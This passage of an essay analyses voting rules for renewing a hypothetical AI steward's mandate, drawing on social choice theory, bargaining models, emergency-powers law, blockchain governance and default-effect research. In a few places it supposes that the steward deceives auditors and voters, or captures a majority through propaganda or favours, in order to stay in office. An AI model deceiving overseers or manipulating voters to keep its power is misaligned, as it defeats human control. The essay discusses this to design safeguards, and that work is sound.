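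Repeated proposals can also weaken the protection of a good fallback. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a proposer who can make successive proposals, each designed to beat whatever the last vote put in place. Suppose, for illustration, that three regions each receive 30 units of public money, the steward controls the remaining 10, and two regions are enough to pass a proposal.

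1. The author offers 31 units each to the first and second regions and nothing to the third. Both accept, and the steward controls 38.
2. The next proposal gives 32 units to the second region, 1 to the third and nothing to the first. The second and third regions accept, and the steward controls 67.
3. The last proposal gives 1 unit to the first region, 2 to the third and nothing to the second. The first and third regions accept, and the steward controls 97.

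The regions in this example are short-sighted, but Ali and colleagues prove that voters who look ahead do no better. The proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default was, even though she cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The result applies where she can play groups off against one another in many ways, as in dividing a budget. It does not apply when the vote is only about how much authority the steward has, because once that authority stands at 3, no other level can win a majority against it. Voters are therefore safer if a renewal decides one thing at a time than if it combines the steward's powers with the distribution of money.

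The fallback can be something other than zero or the existing arrangement. In the 1970s, Oregon allowed its school boards to raise a set amount of tax without voter approval. This amount came from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916, plus 6 percent a year, so a board could not change its own fallback. A mandate could likewise fix in advance a few caretaker powers that the steward would keep if a renewal failed, such as balancing the electrical grid under human supervision.

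The legal fallback may also differ from what happens in practice. The article *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep affecting people's behaviour after the laws expire. Officials who had followed a steward's instructions for ten years might keep following them out of habit after a lapse. Voters who expected this would have less to fear from a lapse, but the lapse would also do less to end the steward's authority.

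### When one decision becomes the next default

A mandate usually comes up for decision more than once. If it continues by default, today's vote also sets the fallback for the next dispute. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) analysed how this affects voting.

In their basic model, two parties choose between two options in every period, and the option in force changes only if both agree. Circumstances vary, so each party sometimes prefers one option and sometimes the other. For a steward, the options are government by the steward and government by people. Both parties might want the steward in a pandemic and want it gone after a scandal. In ordinary years, the party keener on AI wants the steward and the sceptical party does not.

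During the pandemic, the sceptical party wants a steward for the moment but has a reason to refuse one, because it expects the other party to veto the steward's removal once the pandemic ends. After the scandal, the keener party would rather suspend the steward but has a reason to keep it, because it may never get the steward back.

Dziuda and Loeper calculated how large this effect could be. In one example, both parties leaned towards the same option, one strongly and the other only barely. They preferred different options in 34 percent of periods but voted for different ones in 77 percent. When the second party instead leaned slightly the other way, they voted differently in about 90 percent of periods. The effect reinforces itself because each party expects the other to be stubborn, so the option in force will probably last longer, which makes it more important to defend.

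If the parties care enough about the future, they can reach complete gridlock, in which neither accepts a change even when both would like it. The published version of the article, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), shows that this can happen even when the parties' preferences are almost identical. As Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) explains, legislators in this position act rationally even though their votes seem to go against their own interests.

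Dziuda and Loeper's remedy is an automatic expiry date. If the law resets the default to human government every year, whatever the parties decided the year before, a vote for the steward in a pandemic has no effect on the next year's bargaining, so each party can vote for what it wants now. This is a strong argument for default lapse. Jefferson wanted laws to expire so that later majorities could get rid of them, but in this model expiry also makes parties more willing to agree in the first place.

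Another remedy is to let a single body decide by simple majority. The same median voter then decides whether to bring the steward in and whether to remove it, and nobody else can block a change of mind. *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, an earlier paper, models programmes that stay in force until a majority changes them, and also finds that a version of the median voter's preference prevails. The two defaults therefore remain equivalent under repeated voting, as long as one body makes every decision by simple majority.

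Unequal thresholds can have the opposite effect to the one their drafters want. Another of Dziuda and Loeper's examples has three voters, and the middle one usually leans against an option. Under simple majority rule, the option is in force 31 percent of the time. Under a second rule, two votes are enough to adopt it, but abandoning it takes all three. If people voted only on present merits, it would then be in force 45 percent of the time. When they think ahead, the figure is 0.04 percent, because the middle voter will hardly ever agree to something so hard to undo. A steward's mandate that is easy to grant and hard to revoke may therefore never be granted, even in an emergency when most people want one.

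The model assumes that government changes hands immediately and without disruption, so a lapse never causes a power vacuum. Resetting the default to the same option every time can do worse than leaving the last decision in force if circumstances change slowly. In a pandemic that lasted ten years, the steward would need the consent of both parties every year, and one refusal would remove it. Dziuda and Loeper show that some default fixed in advance always does at least as well as leaving the last decision in force, but it may have to vary with circumstances. The law might set the default to the steward during a declared pandemic and to human government otherwise, but somebody would then have to decide when the pandemic was over.

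Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, reached a result more favourable to default continuation. They compared two kinds of public spending. Discretionary spending falls to zero unless the parties agree on a new amount, as under default lapse. Mandatory spending stays at the last agreed level, as under default continuation. In each period of their model, one of two parties proposes how to divide a fixed budget between a public good, which benefits both, and private payments to each.

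Under the discretionary rule, the other party would get nothing if it refused, so the proposer can spend as little on the public good as it likes and keep the rest. Under the mandatory rule, a high level of public spending protects the proposer if it soon loses the power to propose, because the other party cannot then threaten it with zero public spending. Public spending is therefore higher under the mandatory rule. At the outset, both parties can expect to do better under this rule if they are patient, power changes hands often, and they do not disagree too much about the value of the public good.

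Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, tested the model on 150 students, who bargained in pairs over 100 points a round. Given the values the experimenters assigned, a pair did best overall when 65 points went to the public good. Under the discretionary rule, where refusal reset the public good to its minimum, the average accepted proposal gave it 47 points, and students accepted 89 percent of proposals. Under the mandatory rule, where the last agreed level carried over, the average was 57 points and the acceptance rate 77 percent. A poor fallback weakened the responders' bargaining position, as Romer and Rosenthal's model would also predict. However, proposers were more generous than the theory predicted. Under the discretionary rule they gave the other player 11 private points on average, where the prediction was none.

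A steward that divided hospital money impartially might resemble this kind of public good. The party in power would give up the chance to favour its own voters in return for some protection after losing an election, and that protection would last if the steward's authority continued by default. The comparison is less convincing for a steward's authority in general, because the model assumes that both parties benefit from more of the public good. The incentive that raises useful spending under the mandatory rule could also push a steward's authority beyond what most people want.

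The two models favour different rules because they deal with different dangers. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, circumstances change and the parties fail to respond. In the model of Bowen and her colleagues, the parties' values stay the same and the danger is that the party in power will exploit the other. A follow-up, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016), lets the parties' values change over time. It finds that purely discretionary and purely mandatory budgets are both usually inefficient, and that more flexible arrangements, including mandatory programmes with expiry dates, can do better. Similarly, a steward's powers to protect a minority from the party in power could continue by default, while its emergency powers lapse.

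Dziuda and Loeper assume that the current policy does not affect what people later want. They point to other research in which it does, because people invest in ways that suit the existing policy and then vote to keep it. A steward would probably have this effect on a larger scale, as businesses adapted to its rules. In the scale-of-authority example, the median voter wanted 3 at the first vote, and whoever wrote the proposal could win 6 if the fallback was 0. If ten years under the steward led that voter to want 5, the same proposer could win 10, or authority over everything, at the next renewal.

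## Formal models of simple-majority and supermajority thresholds

The scale-of-authority example assumed that half the votes were enough to pass a renewal, but a drafter could require 60 percent or two thirds. The best-known argument against a higher threshold starts from a theorem the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952.

### What a supermajority gives up

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, such as renewing a steward's mandate and ending it. Each voter prefers one option, prefers the other, or is indifferent. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of lecture slides, restates the definition of simple majority: the option that more voters prefer wins, and equal numbers give a tie. May proved that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

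1. Every possible set of votes gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
2. Only the number of votes on each side matters, whoever casts them (anonymity).
3. If all the voters changed sides, the result would change sides too (neutrality).
4. If a vote is tied or favours one option, and one voter then moves towards that option, the option wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts with an equal split. If 40 people vote to renew and 40 vote to end the mandate, and they all change sides, the count is still 40 to 40. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same and neutrality requires it to reverse, so it must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for renewal breaks the tie, and further votes for renewal cannot undo this. The side with more votes therefore always wins.

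A 60 percent threshold for renewal preserves anonymity, since every vote counts once no matter who casts it, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes. But it violates neutrality, because the mandate ends whether 55 percent oppose it or 55 percent support it. In effect, one vote to end the mandate offsets one and a half votes to renew it.

A drafter could restore neutrality by requiring 60 percent for either result. Vermeule (2005) points out in *Absolute Voting Rules* that such symmetric rules produce ties. Here, if neither result reached 60 percent, the default would decide.

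*The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a New Republic review of political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg's history of supermajority rules, argues that her findings suggest such rules are suspect wherever voters have equal political dignity. This objection is strong when voters choose between two candidates, because both deserve fair treatment. But fairness doesn't require treating the renewal and lapse of an AI steward's mandate equally, and a mistake in one direction may do far more harm than a mistake in the other.

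### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a steward is either fit or unfit to govern, and the probability that it is fit, before anybody votes, is π. Each of n voters independently judges its fitness and is right with probability p > 1/2. Renewing an unfit steward does R times as much harm as ending the mandate of a fit one.

Each vote is then a piece of evidence. If p is 0.6, a voter supports a fit steward with probability 0.6 and an unfit one with probability 0.4. A vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds that the steward is fit by 1.5, and a vote against divides them by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters. Renewal does less expected harm than lapse once the odds are better than R to 1, which happens when the number of votes in favour exceeds

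n/2 + ln[R(1 − π)/π] / (2 ln[p/(1 − p)])

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is half the votes. The second is the adjustment for unequal costs and prior beliefs, and it shrinks as voters become better judges.

In an assembly of 101 members who think a steward is equally likely to be fit or unfit, and who regard a wrong renewal as nine times as bad as a wrong lapse, renewal is justified only if the vote raises the odds that the steward is fit above 9 to 1. If each member independently judges correctly with probability 0.6, a vote of 53 to 48 for renewal raises the odds to 7.6 to 1 and a vote of 54 to 47 raises them to 17 to 1, so the threshold is 54 votes. If that probability is 0.51, each vote of the margin multiplies the odds by only 1.04, and the threshold is 78.

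| Harm of a wrong renewal relative to a wrong lapse (R) | Chance that each voter is right (p) | Votes for renewal needed, out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.51 | 78 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 54 |
| 1 | any value above 0.5 | 51 |
| 1/9 | 0.6 | 48 |
| 1/9 | 0.51 | 24 |

The last two rows apply to people who fear a power vacuum nine times as much as they fear an unfit steward. If they can barely judge the steward, they should keep it if at least 24 of 101 votes favor it, which is equivalent to continuing its authority by default unless 78 vote to revoke it. If they can judge it moderately well, the same fear lowers the threshold for keeping it by only three votes. A well-prepared handback would raise R, and so would a longer mandate, since an unfit steward would have more time to do harm.

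A good record raises π, the voters' prior probability that the steward is fit. If π is 90 percent, the prior odds of 9 to 1 exactly cancel an R of 9, and a simple majority is enough. Ten years without incident may not justify that much confidence, since a deceptive steward would also have governed well.

The formula adds a fixed number of votes to one half, whatever the size of the electorate. With an R of 9 and a p of 0.51, the extra is about 27 votes, a large share of an assembly of 101 but a tiny share of a million voters. With the same R, a 60 percent threshold in a referendum with a million voters would be right only if each voter had a 50.0003 percent chance of judging the steward correctly. Dixon and Holden, a legal scholar and an economist, found a similar effect in the US Constitution. A fixed percentage becomes harder to reach as a body grows, because the share in favour varies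 less from one proposal to the next. They calculate that if the two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments was right for the original House of Representatives, the equivalent today would be 53 percent.

A high threshold in a large electorate therefore can't be justified just because one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The case also requires that voters can barely judge the steward, or that they make the same mistakes as one another. The first condition is plausible for a superintelligent steward, because almost nobody may be able to understand its reasons for changing an interest rate. But if voters do little better than chance, giving them something they can judge is better than setting a high threshold. If they do worse than chance because the steward misleads them, each vote in favour is evidence against the steward, and no threshold can make the vote sensible.

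### When voters make the same mistakes

Voters who read the same newspapers or belong to the same party do not judge independently. Suppose an assembly votes 60 to 41 to renew, the odds that the steward is fit were 1 to 1 before the vote, and each judgement has a 0.6 probability of being correct. If the members judged independently, the vote raises the odds to more than 2,000 to 1. If the members on each side copied their party leader, the vote contains only two judgements, which cancel, and the odds remain 1 to 1. A threshold just above the largest party's share would at least force its leader to persuade somebody outside the party.

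Habit can also bias voters toward renewal. If 70 percent of people would vote to renew a fit steward and 60 percent would vote to renew an unfit one, a result of 62 percent in favour suggests that the steward is unfit. If wrongly renewing and wrongly removing a steward are equally bad, the best threshold in any large electorate is about 65 percent. Status-quo bias is therefore a better argument for a supermajority than the fear of an unfit steward, but a drafter would need to know how strong the bias is. If voters were instead biased against renewal, because they blamed the steward for every misfortune, the threshold should be below half.

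A more serious problem arises when all voters rely on one source, such as an official audit. Suppose the audit misleads them one time in ten. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the audit is sound and 0.4 when it misleads. Even a unanimous vote of a million people cannot raise the odds that renewal is right above 9 to 1, because the audit may have misled them all. If a wrong renewal is nine times as bad as a wrong lapse, no voting threshold is high enough to justify renewal.

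A second audit by an unconnected team, presented to a separate group of voters, could raise the odds to 81 to 1 if both groups voted to renew. An independent source of information is worth more here than any number of extra votes. A second audit does not help if the steward can deceive both teams, because both groups would again depend on a single misleading source.

### Hold-outs and captured majorities

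A high renewal threshold gives power to whoever can withhold the last few votes needed. If renewal needs 60 percent and 55 percent already support it, a group with 6 percent of the votes can demand concessions, such as a subsidy for its region or an exemption from the steward's rules. Vermeule notes that majorities can get past a supermajority rule by paying off part of the minority. If the steward controls public money, its supporters have ample funds for such payments, and a group that has won a favour from the steward then has a reason to keep it in office.

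Supermajorities usually protect people who care intensely about an issue from a majority that cares less. Vermeule's typical case is a minority that wants to keep doing something the majority would mildly prefer to forbid. He argues that this justifies letting a minority block a new rule but not letting it impose one. On this reasoning, 41 percent of voters may block another ten years under a steward. A 60 percent revocation threshold is much harder to justify, because it lets 41 percent keep everybody else under the steward. A defender of the steward could reply that lapse also imposes government by people, but an ordinary majority can vote a human government out at the next election.

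The same asymmetry matters if the steward, or somebody who profits from it, tries to capture voters through propaganda or favours. To stay in office, the steward needs 60 percent of the vote under a 60 percent renewal threshold, half under simple majority, and only a little over 40 percent under a 60 percent revocation threshold. A supermajority requirement therefore protects against a captured majority only if it applies to renewal, since applying it to revocation reduces the number of votes the steward needs. A foreign government that wanted the steward gone would need to win over only 41 percent of voters under a 60 percent renewal threshold, but 60 percent under a 60 percent revocation threshold.

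*When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that some limits on majorities strengthen democracy while others subvert it. It adds that treating them all alike leads people to preserve undemocratic ones. A limit on renewing an AI steward's mandate is easiest to defend where the majority might otherwise give up its power to choose again.

No threshold can restrain a majority that will get its way whatever the rules say. Vermeule's paper on such dominant majorities discusses a principle, which he traces to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that the law should let them win with as little harm as possible. If 59 percent of citizens are determined to keep obeying a steward, and its mandate lapses because renewal requires 60 percent, the country may have two governments, and the one without legal authority may be the stronger.

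### Thresholds that rise with each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) proposed a voting threshold that rises over time for extending emergency powers after a terrorist attack, including the power to detain people on mere suspicion. The executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had met. The emergency would then lapse unless a majority approved it for two or three months. Extending it for two more months would require 60 percent, the next two months 70 percent, and any later extension 80 percent.

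Ackerman thought repeated votes by simple majority were too weak a check, because legislators who keep approving emergency powers stop thinking of them as exceptional. He expected that in a divided society no government could keep 80 percent support for long unless the attacks continued. He also expected a president who would soon need the opposition's votes to use the powers more carefully. The rising threshold also lets legislators with doubts vote for the emergency at first, when their votes hardly matter, and against it later without looking weak.

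He checked whether the US House of Representatives, which has 435 members, had enough of them. The American Civil Liberties Union had scored the members on 15 votes, and 176 had sided with it at least 60 percent of the time. That is just enough to block an extension that needs 60 percent of the vote. Blocking one that needs 80 percent takes only 88 members, and 115 had sided with the organisation at least 80 percent of the time. Even so, the Patriot Act had passed by overwhelming margins just after the September 2001 attacks.

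Ackerman wanted to avoid rules like those in Israel, Germany and Poland. Israel's parliament could renew a state of emergency every year by simple majority, and the country had been in one since its creation. Germany's constitution lets a state of defence, declared when an armed attack is imminent, continue until both houses vote to end it. Poland allows one extension of 60 days, after which the emergency ends even if the danger remains. Ackerman called the Polish limit an invitation to lawlessness, because a government that still faced a real threat would probably ignore it.

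The closest model for his proposal was South Africa, where later extensions, each of up to three months, need the votes of 60 percent of the members of parliament. But the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, so it could pass every extension alone. A two-thirds threshold would have required 267 votes, one more than the party had. Even that threshold does not constrain a government whose allies hold more than two thirds of the seats, as El Salvador's repeated renewals of its emergency powers show.

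A rising threshold suits a steward less well than it suits emergency powers. Ackerman wanted emergencies to end, and ordinary government could take over when they did. If the steward replaces ordinary government, a lapse does more harm with every term, as experienced officials retire. After 40 years, 21 percent of voters could end a mandate when ending it was most dangerous. The error-cost formula supports a rising threshold only if something else outweighs this growing harm, such as voters becoming worse judges or renewing more and more out of habit. The proposal is more convincing for a steward that receives extra powers in a crisis while people continue to govern.

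Ackerman also proposed that after a lapse, the threshold for declaring a new emergency should fall by the same steps by which it had risen. A legislature that had needed 80 percent would need 70 percent after two months, then 60 and finally 50. Applying this rule to a steward that narrowly lost a renewal would limit how long a small minority could keep it out, though people would have to live with the fallback in the meantime.

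### Counting the people who stay away

Vermeule argues that whether a threshold is a share of the votes cast or of everyone entitled to vote matters at least as much as the percentage. He calls more than half of all members, including absent ones, an absolute majority. In a 100-member assembly, a proposal with 40 votes for and 20 against has two thirds of the votes cast but no absolute majority.

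An absolute-majority rule prevents a minority from renewing a mandate while its opponents are absent. In the same assembly, with a quorum of 51 and a simple-majority rule, a vote of 26 to 25 could renew a mandate that 74 members opposed. The majority might be unable to reverse this when everybody returned. If 24 of the 49 absent members disliked the renewal but voted against repeal to avoid another upheaval, the repeal vote would end 50 to 50 and fail. An absolute-majority rule would block the original renewal, but it would also block one supported by 50 votes to 20. Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, compares the rule to an insurance policy, under which the majority accepts more difficulty in passing what it wants in return for protection when its members are away. He concludes that under plausible conditions the rule is better than requiring either a simple majority or a supermajority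 of the votes cast.

An absolute-majority rule also looks more democratic than it is. At the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, Roger Sherman proposed that treaties should need a majority of the whole Senate instead of two thirds of the senators present, arguing that this would be "less embarrassing". Vermeule adds that absent members can defeat a proposal without openly opposing it, which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham condemned as a way to evade responsibility. If renewing a steward's mandate required an absolute majority, legislators who feared the steward could help to end its mandate by staying at home. If revoking the mandate required an absolute majority, their absence would help the steward, so they would have to oppose it in public. A secret ballot would protect them in both cases.

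Absolute majorities are much harder to reach in a referendum. Vermeule cites a history of Ohio's constitution, which between 1851 and 1912 required amendments to win a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left the question blank. Only 9 of 34 passed, although most won a majority of the votes on the question. A steward that had to win a majority of all registered voters would leave office whenever turnout fell below half.

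Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token-holders vote on changes to its software, used a threshold that moved with turnout. In a post written before the network's launch, Polkadot explained that it wanted to avoid quorums, partly because minorities had defeated votes by staying away, with some politicians even jumping out of windows to do so. Kusama's *Governance V1*, the archived guide to the system, describes three ways of counting. Simple majority applied when most of the network's elected council backed a proposal. A proposal from the public passed only if

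votes against / √turnout < votes in favour / √electorate

and a proposal with the unanimous backing of the council passed if

votes against / √electorate < votes in favour / √turnout

as Indigo Protocol's *AQB & Minimum Quorum* and Interlay, the documentation of two other blockchain projects, write out. Turnout and electorate are numbers of tokens. The formulas give these thresholds:

| Turnout | Share in favour that a public proposal had to exceed | Share in favour that a unanimous council proposal had to exceed |
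|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 77 percent | 23 percent |
| 25 percent | two thirds | one third |
| 75 percent | 54 percent | 46 percent |
| 100 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

In Kusama's own example, a public proposal failed with 57 percent of the vote, 600 to 450, because at a turnout of half the tokens it needed almost 59 percent.

For a steward, the main attraction of Polkadot's public formula is that opponents gain nothing by boycotting the vote, because each additional vote against makes a proposal harder to pass. In the earlier quorum example, a boycott by 30 percent of the electorate defeated the 45 percent who wanted to renew. Under this formula, renewal would pass whether or not the 30 percent voted. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum level of support. If only 1 percent of the electorate voted, a renewal with 91 percent in favour would pass, so a mandate would also need a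 minimum number of votes in favour.

The council's formula can require opponents of a proposal to win a supermajority to block it. If a quarter of the electorate voted, a unanimous council could pass its proposal against the wishes of almost two thirds of the voters. A parliament with the same power over a steward's renewal would come close to choosing each time whether the steward's authority lapsed or continued by default, which would be dangerous if the steward had influence over parliament.

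Polkadot has since replaced this system, and thresholds no longer depend on who makes the proposal. According to Polkadot's current documentation, the share of votes in favour needed to pass a proposal starts at 100 percent and falls towards 50 percent during the voting period. A proposal also needs enough support, which is the share of all tokens that vote in favour or abstain. Votes against are excluded from support because they could otherwise help a proposal to pass. Both conditions must hold continuously for a set period, which makes it harder to swing the result at the last minute. The strictest thresholds apply to the most powerful decisions, such as replacing the network's software (Polkadot, 2024). A steward's mandate could likewise have a higher renewal threshold for control of the army than for control of the bus timetable.

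Polkadot's arithmetic would work the same way in a national vote, but its voting record is a weaker guide. Polkadot weights votes by how many tokens people own and how long they agree to lock them up, so it violates May's anonymity condition, which a vote on a steward should satisfy.

### Letting a minority force a vote

If a mandate continues by default, the threshold for revoking it matters only if opponents can bring revocation to a vote. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, collects cases in which a minority can start a procedure. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can demand that members' votes be recorded by name, and in some states a set share of the electorate can force a recall election. He argues that such rules make majorities answer publicly for their decisions. The rules nearly always let minorities set the agenda only, and he knows of no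 legislature that formally lets a minority change the law.

Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can likewise put a case on its docket. But Amar (2025) points out in *Interpreting Government Practices* that five justices can dismiss the case at any time, even if the other four object. A steward's supporters should not have this power, because they could cancel every vote they expected to lose, so the minority should be able to insist on a vote even though the majority decides the result.

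In the error model, an unlimited right to call votes makes it more likely that a fit steward will be wrongly removed. With 101 independent voters and a p of 0.6, a simple majority wrongly removes a fit steward about 2 percent of the time. If opponents could call ten votes during a term, and voters judged afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrong removal would be about 19 percent. A waiting period after each failed attempt would limit the risk, and so would a revocation threshold slightly above half. But if the waiting period were too long, a steward's supporters could call an early vote themselves, win it, and block any real challenge until the period ended.

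Vermeule considers the objection that a majority can reverse whatever a minority starts. One of his answers is to give minorities power over actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. Under Congress's Seven Member Rule, for example, a minority of members on certain committees can require the executive to disclose information. A mandate could similarly let one fifth of parliament publish an audit of the steward or the steward's own records of how it reached a decision.

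Ackerman expected that a rising threshold would tempt the executive to hide its mistakes, since the executive would need votes from people with no loyalty to it. His plan therefore gives opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition names three candidates to chair each committee, and the majority picks the one it finds least offensive. The committees get immediate access to all documents and report to the legislature before every vote on an extension. A committee overseeing an AI steward would gain little from access to documents unless it had experts, and AI systems independent of the steward, that could tell whether the records were complete.

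## Experiments on inertia and default options

A higher renewal threshold can offset a habit of voting yes, but only if the drafter knows roughly how strong the habit is. Nobody has measured that habit in votes on an AI steward. Economists and psychologists have measured how firmly people stick with their existing health plans, investments and newspaper subscriptions. These are much smaller decisions, but the results give a rough idea of how habit might affect a renewal vote.

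### Preferring what is already there

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree, to make hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in shares of either of two companies, treasury securities or municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and would cost almost nothing to move. Municipal bonds were the choice of 32 percent of students when the inheritance was cash, 47 percent when it was already in municipal bonds, and 21 percent when it was in one of the other investments.

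Across all the questions, the share of students who chose an option that was already in place came to about

0.177 + 0.83 × the share who chose it when nothing was in place

If two candidates would tie on equal terms, this formula gives the incumbent 59 percent and the challenger 41. Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered the example as a metaphor and did not claim it explains elections. Taken at face value, the formula would let a steward win a simple majority when only 39 percent of voters would choose it over human government on equal terms. A 60 percent threshold would raise that figure to about 51 percent, almost exactly canceling the bias. Setting a threshold this way would be rash, because the students had nothing at stake and the bias varied considerably between questions.

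The formula also gives the existing option a bigger relative advantage when there are more alternatives. Suppose a ballot lists the steward and three rival plans for human government, and each would get a quarter of the vote on equal terms. The steward would get 38.5 percent and each rival 20.5 percent. If the option with the most votes won, a steward that only 9 percent of voters would choose on equal terms could still narrowly come first. A ballot that asked only whether the steward should stay, and left the choice among the rival plans to a later vote, would avoid this problem.

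People also defend their own earlier decisions. In a classroom exercise that Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe, more than 90 percent of students chose to launch a promising new product. After learning that its first year had gone badly, about 60 percent decided to keep investing. Other students read the same bad news about a product that different managers had launched, and only about 35 percent of them kept investing. Voters who approved the original handover might be just as reluctant to admit a mistake. The evidence is mixed, though. When students chose an airline's fleet for one year and then again for the next, the bias was statistically significant in only two of the four versions.

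Outside the classroom, Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied health insurance at Harvard, where employees kept their plan each year unless they switched. New employees, who had no existing plan to keep, served as a comparison group. In 1986, among staff aged 42 to 51, about 23 percent of recent hires chose the long-dominant Blue Cross plan, while 43 percent of those hired before 1980 were still in it. In a typical year, only 3 or 4 percent of employees changed plans. Pensions showed similar inertia. University staff could change the split of their contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, but only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so.

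An exception to this inertia came in 1985, when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan and 466 members of its standard plan moved to it, far more than moved to any of the unfamiliar plans. Voters who would oppose a full lapse might likewise accept the same steward with narrower powers, so a ballot that offers only full renewal or full lapse could overstate support for the present mandate.

Researchers would struggle to find a comparison group like Harvard's new employees in a country with a steward. The youngest voters would have grown up under the steward, and immigrants from countries with human governments would be used to being governed by people.

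*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of American online workers, 311 in the first and 316 in the second. The researchers published their plans before collecting data. They found the bias in questions about a road-safety budget, an investment and a college job, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. In the first group, the smallest effect in the budget question was about as large as the gap between 39 and 61 percent. Effects in the job question ranged from small to large, and those in the investment question were mostly small.

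Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car question failed because changing a colour costs nothing and carries no uncertainty, whereas people may imagine costs in moving to a new job even when the question mentions none. If so, the preference for the existing arrangement would be strong in a vote to replace a steward, because replacement would be costly and uncertain. Part of that preference would be reasonable caution, and the vote count would not show how much was caution and how much was bias.

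### The legal default and the familiar arrangement

In most of these studies, the option people get by doing nothing is also the one they are used to. The same is true if the steward's authority continues by default. If it lapses by default, doing nothing ends government by the steward, which people are used to after ten years.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared an opt-in rule with an opt-out rule. It drew on a theory that defaults influence people in three ways: accepting the default takes no effort (ease), people read it as advice (endorsement), and people treat it as something they already have (endowment). Defaults had more effect where people took them for advice or for the status quo.

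| Source of influence | Under default lapse | Under default continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | towards ending the mandate | towards keeping the steward |
| Endorsement | probably towards ending the mandate | towards keeping the steward |
| Endowment | towards keeping the steward | towards keeping the steward |

A scheduled vote removes most of the influence of ease. Marking yes on a ballot is no harder than marking no, and abstention favours lapse only if renewal requires a share of the whole electorate. Endorsement is easy to override, because a government that wants the steward to stay will say so, and the steward may be the adviser voters trust most. Endowment still has an influence, and it favours renewal.

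An expiry date can therefore ensure that people decide whether to renew the mandate, but it does not make them neutral. A drafter who expects default lapse to counteract status-quo bias is assuming that the legal default will outweigh ten years of familiarity with the steward.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that opt-out rules raised uptake of the default option by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 found a clear increase, ten found no clear effect, and two found a decrease.

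A larger analysis set off a dispute over how far to trust such averages. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations in an early version and 0.43 in the version that critics discussed. For defaults alone, it was 0.62 in the early version. Mertens and colleagues noticed that small studies tended to report large effects, a sign that researchers may have left failures unpublished. They calculated that the overall average would drop to 0.03 if this bias were severe, but thought the evidence only partly supported that assumption.

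Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. Their correction, which weighs several models of how unpublished failures distort a literature, reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence for that group undecided. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, drew on 269 earlier meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in journal articles but by 1.4 points in 126 government trials.

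Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrected models imply large differences between nudges, so some must have real effects even though the average is close to zero. The models' estimate that many negative results are missing depends on the assumption that true effects spread evenly around their average. If most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same with few failures hidden. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different studies at all.

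For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that failed studies had gone unpublished, although they warned that their tests are unreliable when results vary so much. Defaults probably change what people choose, but the 27-point average is a poor forecast for a new setting. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire. To learn how strongly a default would affect decisions about a steward's mandate, a country would have to test it, perhaps by letting some of the steward's minor powers lapse by default in some regions and continue in others.

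### Subscriptions that renew or cancel themselves

Subscriptions come closer to a mandate, because they run for a term and then either continue or stop. In "Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia" (2022), Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain report a field experiment with a large European newspaper. Some readers, chosen at random, saw an offer of a cheap trial that turned into a full-price subscription unless they cancelled. Others saw a trial that ended unless they chose to continue. Readers who had accepted automatic renewal were more likely to be paying after the trial.

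More surprisingly, roughly a quarter to a third of the readers who would have taken a trial that cancelled automatically turned it down when it renewed automatically. Over the next two years, about 10 percent fewer people ever subscribed in the group offered automatic renewal than in the group offered automatic cancellation. Many readers apparently avoided the trial because they expected to forget to cancel.

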